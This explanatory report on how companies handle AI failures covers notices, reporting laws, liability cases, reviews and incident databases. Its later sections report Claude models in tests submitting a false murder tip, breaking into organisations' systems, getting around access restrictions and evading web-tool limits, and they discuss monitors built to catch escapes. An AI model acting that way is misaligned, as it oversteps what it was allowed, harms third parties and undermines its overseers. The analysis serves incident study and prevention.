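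A rough calculation suggests that a company need not be very sure of a fault before telling users about it. Suppose a coding tool has 10,000 users and staff suspect a fault. If each user takes a minute to read a notice, that is about 167 hours in total. If the fault is real, the notice saves 500 users from each spending two hours looking for errors in their own work, or 1,000 hours in total. The notice is then expected to save more time than it takes if the chance of a real fault is above about 17%. This leaves out the harm from frequent false alarms, which lead people to ignore notices. The company can limit that harm by writing only to users whom the fault may have affected and saying plainly how sure it is.

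For most failures that users can do something about, it seems best for the company to send a short notice as soon as it has good evidence of the problem, and a fuller account once it has confirmed the cause. In the first notice, the company should say what went wrong, when, whom it affected and what those users can do. It should also admit what it doesn't know and give a time for the next update, so that users don't have to guess whether anyone is still working on the problem. Any legal deadline for telling regulators is a separate matter.

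The following notice is for an invented incident at the clothing shop. Staff have corrected the assistant's answer but haven't found the source of the error.

> **Our assistant gave some customers the wrong return deadline**
>
> Between 9 a.m. on Monday and 2 p.m. on Wednesday, the assistant in our app told about 600 customers that they had 30 days to return an item. The correct deadline is 60 days. We are sorry for this mistake.
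>
> You are receiving this message because our records show that you got the wrong answer. If you kept something because of it, you can return it until June 30, even if your 60 days have passed. If you no longer have the item, reply to this message and we will refund what you would have received.
>
> We corrected the answer on Wednesday afternoon and tested it in the app. We do not yet know where the wrong number came from, so please check any other answer about our policies against the returns and delivery pages on our website.
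>
> We will write again by 5 p.m. on Friday, even if we are still investigating.
>
> Joan Pike, customer service manager

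## Reporting the incident and preventing a repeat

After the clothing shop has told its customers that the assistant gave the wrong return deadline, it may also have to tell others, such as a regulator or the company that supplies the model. It then has to prevent the error from happening again.

### Duties to tell a government

Lawmakers and regulators have recently written reporting rules specifically for AI. The table gives the main ones as of early December 2026.

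| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules start |
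| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Companies that signed its safety chapter, for their most capable models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | In use since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable kind | Mainly deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 1, 2026 |
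| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Broadly similar incidents | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |

High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Article 73 of the AI Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act separately requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and following the voluntary code of practice is one way to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce that requirement since August 2026.

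The deadlines generally run from when the company learns of the incident. Under Article 73, a provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must tell the authority before investigating in any way that alters the system and might hide the cause.

Most wrong or embarrassing answers fall far below these thresholds. The shop's customers lost refunds, which is not serious harm in the legal sense, and a shop assistant is not a high-risk system. Gemini's pictures, ChatGPT's goblins and the faults in Claude Code would not have met the thresholds either. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

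*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died. The parents allege that ChatGPT gave him details of suicide methods and at times discouraged him from telling his family. A company that had signed the EU code would have 10 days to report such a death after learning that its model might have contributed to it.

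Reporting thresholds are high partly for practical reasons. If a product gives 10 million answers a day and 0.1% are wrong, reporting every error would produce 10,000 reports a day. But they also leave out small losses that add up. If an assistant cost a million people $10 each, or $10 million in total, its maker might not have to report anything under these rules.

For an ordinary business, older laws are often more relevant. If the shop's assistant showed one customer another's order, EU data protection law would normally require the shop to notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Data protection authorities can also act quickly. In 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data after a leak of conversations and payment details, and gave it 20 days to report what it had done to comply. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT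 in Italy and restored it that spring after fixing several of the problems, according to Popchanovska and colleagues.

The shop should also report the incident to the company that supplies its model, even if no law requires it. If the model tends to invent deadlines, other shops probably have the same problem, and only the supplier can see the pattern.

### Who pays for a false statement

A failure that nobody has to report can still lead to a lawsuit. The best-known ruling is Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, but according to another page on the airline's site, they could not claim it after travelling. Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have checked that page.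 The tribunal disagreed because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is right and another wrong. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and awarded Moffatt about C$812.

Before the ruling, an airline representative had admitted that the chatbot was misleading. The airline had said it would update the chatbot but had not paid the refund to the customer who had relied on it.

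Other courts have reached different results on different facts. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, did not believe the claim and never published it. That September, a court in Hamburg temporarily barred xAI from repeating Grok's false claim that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact. The court treated the claim, which was posted from Grok's account, as xAI's statement.

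In a ruling that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China sided with an AI company whose chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that a chatbot can't make a binding promise on the company's behalf, that the company had taken reasonable precautions, and that the user had not shown any real loss.

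These rulings come from different legal systems, and Moffatt does not bind even other tribunals in its own province. But they suggest that a company is most at risk of liability when its assistant misstates the company's own terms and a customer loses money by believing it. The clothing shop's position is much closer to Air Canada's than to OpenAI's. A general warning that AI can make mistakes may not help the shop much, because it knows its own policy and can easily check answers against it.

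People who pass on a false answer may also be liable. A federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and two firms in California had to pay the other side $31,000 over a similar failure.

By December 9, 2026, EU countries must also apply a new directive on defective products, which treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed data without proving that the maker was careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a missed refund.

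### A false murder tip and a late notice

Sometimes someone other than a user or regulator has the strongest claim to be told about an incident. On July 18, 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a website run by the Philadelphia police.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. On a page with a police tip form, the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

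The notification email went to spam. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), nobody at Anthropic or the police knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28. Anthropic told the police on October 7 and published a report two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another 9 to tell the police, so detection accounted for almost 90% of the 81-day delay. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have shortened the first 72 days, and the tip probably did not meet the threshold of any of the AI reporting rules. Still, a phone call would have been enough to warn the police, and nine days is a long time to leave a false statement in a murder file.

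Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

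Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems a fair description of what happened, but it is not much evidence that the safeguards worked. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a report from the Associated Press, says the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police. If the tip had reached them, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist. The police said unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators".

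Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It could have only banned models from submitting forms, but most of the cases in its report did not involve forms, so that would have left other routes open. The suspension did not directly affect customers because it applied only to Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic said it was also changing its training to make Claude less likely to work around a restriction when it can't complete a task.

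### Searching for incidents that nobody noticed

Before the tip, Anthropic had already found another failure long after the event. In July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the intrusions at the time. Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI disclosed a similar breach.

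Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, but missed some such transcripts. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and they revealed a fourth break-in, from January. In all four cases, a faulty setup had connected Claude to the open internet, although Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access.

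Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first flagged the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those, a task that would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work at one minute per transcript. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the known cases again is a useful check, because a search that missed them would be inadequate. But four cases are too few to show how many unknown ones the search would catch, especially if Anthropic designed it with those four in mind. Anthropic announced the result on September 9 and found the Philadelphia tip 19 days later. Anthropic considers the tip much less serious than a break-in, so the two findings are consistent, but they show how much the result of such a search depends on what the company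 decides to look for.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automatic monitor that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor could have stopped the break-ins, but it might well have missed the tip, because Claude was supposed to be on the web in that test and its most suspicious action was filling in a form.

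### A review that leads to changes

Once an incident is over, the people who handled it should meet to review it, preferably within a week or two, while they still remember why they made each decision. They should ask what made the mistake easy to make rather than whom to punish, because staff who expect punishment have a good reason to leave things out.

The review should start with a timeline of when the fault began, when the first sign of it appeared, when someone recognised it, and when it stopped. In the shop example, suppose staff traced the wrong deadline to a Monday morning update that added last year's policy folder to the search index. About 600 customers got the wrong answer in the 53 hours before staff corrected it, or roughly 11 an hour.

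Next, the group should look for missed warnings. Suppose a customer complained at noon on Monday, three hours after the fault began, and an employee assumed the customer had misread the answer. If that complaint had led to an immediate correction, only about 34 customers would have received the wrong deadline. Improving how staff handle complaints could therefore prevent more harm than speeding up the repair by an hour.

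The group should then turn the failure into a test, so that the same error can't recur unnoticed. The test should also cover related errors. A single question about the return deadline would catch an exact repeat, but it would miss an answer that quotes last year's delivery charges.

Finally, every change needs one named owner, a date, and some evidence that would show whether it happened. The table continues the invented example.

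| Change | Owner | Due | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove old policies from the search index | Search engineer | June 5 | A search for last year's wording returns nothing |
| Add 40 policy questions to the tests that run after every index update | Test engineer | June 12 | The tests fail when someone puts the old folder back in a test copy |
| Send any complaint about a policy answer to the on-call engineer | Customer service manager | June 12 | A practice complaint reaches the engineer within 30 minutes |
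| Delete the temporary deadline from the system prompt | Product manager | June 19 | The assistant still gives the right deadline without it |

Someone other than the owners should check the list later, perhaps after three months. An owner may report an item as done even though the new test never runs or the alert goes to an employee who has left. Recreating the fault in a test copy is much better evidence than the owner's report. The last item depends on the first two, because the temporary line would hide any remaining fault in the index.

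A small company can't hold a review for every odd answer. If a review takes five people two hours and the resulting changes take another 40 hours, the total is 50 hours of work. That is reasonable for an error that affected 600 customers, but not for one sentence in Portuguese. The shop could keep a log of minor failures and hold a review when the same kind appears three times.

### Shared records of incidents

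A review mainly helps the company that carries it out, because other companies can learn from the failure only if someone publishes an account of it. Three public collections gather such cases, mostly from news reports: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor.

The collections are useful for finding precedents but a poor guide to how often AI fails, because failures in private conversations rarely make the news. They also differ in what they count as an incident, and the same event may appear in more than one collection. An increase in entries could therefore reflect more failures, more users or more journalists writing about AI.

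Entries can also become outdated. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated September 1, lists break-ins at three organisations between April and July. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January. AI wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as its official view.

Companies could fill some of these gaps by sharing incidents with one another. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 experts ranked ways to improve AI security. They ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, and response playbooks third in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but they don't list sharing or playbooks among the recommendations closest to their business.

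Companies have reasons not to report incidents, including lawsuits, bad publicity and the risk of showing attackers a weakness. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s through a confidential system, run by NASA, where US pilots and others report mistakes and near misses. An AI version could record the model, the faulty layer, how long detection took and which repair worked, without naming the company. It would be especially useful for near misses like the Philadelphia tip, because most legal reporting rules don't cover them.

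### What 9,705 entries show about responses

Popchanovska and colleagues used the three collections to study what organisations, courts and others do after an AI incident. They started with 9,705 entries, 7,027 of them from the OECD, and took one news article for each. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to list the actions each article described after the incident. It found none in 2,803 articles. It then gave 6,893 of the rest up to five labels each from a list of 32 types of response.

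The list extends an earlier one from MIT, which drew on 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. Those frameworks mostly cover measures a company can plan, such as testing and monitoring. Popchanovska and colleagues added categories for what appeared in the news, including lawsuits, compensation and denial. The table shows how common some of the added categories were, giving the range across the three collections.

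| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or lawmakers | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation and other financial or market measures | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training or support for people | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Recorded denials were rare, with 288 cases in all. Popchanovska and colleagues think the true share is higher, because an article usually records a denial only if the company makes it openly, and a company that stays silent or delays may never appear in the news. They also count legal defences as court action rather than denial. The low count is therefore weak evidence that most companies follow situational crisis communication theory, under which denial suits only false rumours. The high share of legal action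 probably reflects journalists' interests too, since a lawsuit is more newsworthy than a corrected search index.

The labels are fairly consistent but not always right. Two people separately labelled a sample of 300 entries and had 66% of their combined labels in common, while the model had 76% in common with one and 81% with the other. The people and the model were given only the labels' names, not definitions, so they could agree and still misapply a label. One entry was labelled a denial because a company executive had told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you." Another, about ChatGPT falsely calling a Norwegian man a murderer, received the label for restricting a system because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended a different product.

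Most importantly, Popchanovska and colleagues say they recorded the responses that articles reported, but not whether the organisations carried them out or whether they reduced harm or prevented a repeat. An announced response may not last. After errors in its AI-written articles, the news site CNET told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write them, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. To find out which responses work, researchers would have to follow the same products for months or years and count later failures.

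### When failures return

Grok's failures are public, so they allow a small, informal version of such a study. After Grok's posts about South Africa in May 2025, xAI promised prompt reviews and 24-hour monitoring, but these did not prevent the failure that July. The reviews may have worked as designed, since the old instructions came back by a different route. The monitoring is harder to defend, because a team watching around the clock should have noticed praise for Hitler much sooner.

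xAI then removed the old code, but Grok kept failing. In November 2025, it claimed in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, a common form of Holocaust denial. That month it also told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Musk blamed on adversarial prompting. Around the new year, people used Grok to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Journalists still got some such images weeks later. Regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations under online safety laws rather than AI incident rules.

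The July repair could not have prevented the images, which came from another feature. If xAI really had removed the three lines it blamed in July, Grok's Holocaust denial in November shows that something else was enough to produce similar content. This supports Solomon Messing's suspicion that the prompt was not the whole cause, although the new models xAI released in the meantime could have introduced a new fault. Grok's record may also look worse than its rivals' partly because so many of its answers are public.

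In all of these failures, nothing stopped the harmful output before people saw it. Changing the instructions that caused the last failure doesn't fix that. A reliable check on posts and images before they appear could have reduced the harm in most cases, whatever the cause, though it would also have blocked some harmless content.

A period without failures after a repair is weaker evidence that the repair worked than it seems. Suppose a product has a serious failure every two months on average, at random times, and the company makes a repair that does nothing. The next two months still have a 37% chance of passing without a failure, and the next six have a 5% chance. Grok's failures in February, May and July 2025 were a little over two months apart, so an August and September without one would have been very weak evidence that the problem was fixed.

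Anthropic's failures in 2025 and 2026 had different causes, but both times users noticed before the company did. A company can spot such a pattern by recording who noticed each failure and how long they took to notice it, along with the technical cause. If users noticed first in three consecutive incidents, the next month of engineering time is probably better spent on monitoring than on another change to the prompt.
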